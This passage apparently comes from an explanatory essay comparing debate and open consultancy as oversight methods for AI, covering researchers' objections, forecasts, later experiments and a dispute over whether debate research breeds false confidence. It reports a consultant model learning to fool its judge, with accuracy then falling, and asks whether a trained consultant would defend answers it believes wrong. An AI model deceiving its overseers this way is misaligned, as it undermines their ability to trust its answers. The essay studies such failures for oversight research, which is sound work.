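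He gave another example in which the judge can read only Spanish, the source text is usually in another language, and the expert doesn't know this. In a debate, the judge would mostly have to guess. An open consultant would still argue for the truth every time, in case the judge could read the text. Open consultancy also lets a model do a long calculation before it commits to an answer. A debater with an assigned answer has less reason to do the calculation, since half the time it would help the other side.

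One of the researchers who ran the original consultancy experiments replied in the comments that they had given consultants a random side to measure how much information each method gave the judge. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. The researcher also pointed out that real debate training would let the model choose its answer too, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate. Roger said he hadn't really considered this use of debate as a reward and agreed that it would have the same advantages.

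Khan objected to the assumption that an argument is equally convincing in any setting. He said he could write a plausible case that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one if shown it alone, but would have to choose if shown both. Comparing the arguments may therefore make the truth more convincing, in which case c > w can hold in a debate and fail in a consultancy. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better for very smart AI systems. He thought that when this would start to matter, and on which tasks, was an empirical question.

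He gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on questions about long stories, and a 50% chance that one that reasoned first would beat them on very hard science questions. He didn't think the mixed results Kenton and colleagues got with prompted models settled the matter, and he wanted to see whether a consultant trained to be convincing would eventually defend answers it believed were wrong.

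Nobody seems to have run exactly that experiment, but Google DeepMind's 2026 training came close. Roger had noted that ordinary RLHF is almost the same as open consultancy. DeepMind's plain AI feedback is similar to open consultancy too, because the model chose its own answer and was rewarded for convincing a judge. At its peak, this method did nearly as well as debate, but its accuracy fell once the model had learned to fool the judge. Elasky and colleagues also let their consultants choose which answer to defend, and debate still did better for three of their five pairs of models.

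Roger was therefore right about the baseline, and the older gaps between debate and consultancy probably overstate debate's value. His hope that open consultancy would often be the better method looks weaker, though his predictions about stories and science questions remain untested. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) goes further and rejects judge accuracy as the main measure. It proposes measuring how much more a model scores for defending the true answer than for defending the false one. This is closer to what matters in training, where the model responds to that difference. All of these arguments support improving debate experiments rather than running fewer of them.

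### Whether debate research creates false confidence

A commenter in the 2024 discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper argued for less debate research. The commenter expected it to produce something that appears to work before something that does, and feared that companies would then take risks they would otherwise have avoided. The commenter also thought that government officials who saw several company safety teams working on debate might assume experts considered it good enough. The commenter preferred research that assumes the worst case, which they thought was more likely to uncover fundamental problems.

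The defender replied that this objection would count against most safety work in any field. The people who introduced seat belts probably didn't worry much that drivers would become more reckless, and safety work of that kind still reduced risk overall. The defender also thought that if everyone stopped trying to build safe AI, companies would develop more capable systems at almost the same speed. The commenter answered that AI is too different from cars for the comparison to be very informative.

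Neither of them had evidence about how companies react when a safety method looks promising. But the people closest to debate have since been fairly open about its problems. UK AISI's safety case leaves blanks where evidence should be, and Irving says publicly that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments. Similarly, Resolution says it stays outside the AI companies so that it is free to say so loudly if it finds only obstacles to alignment.
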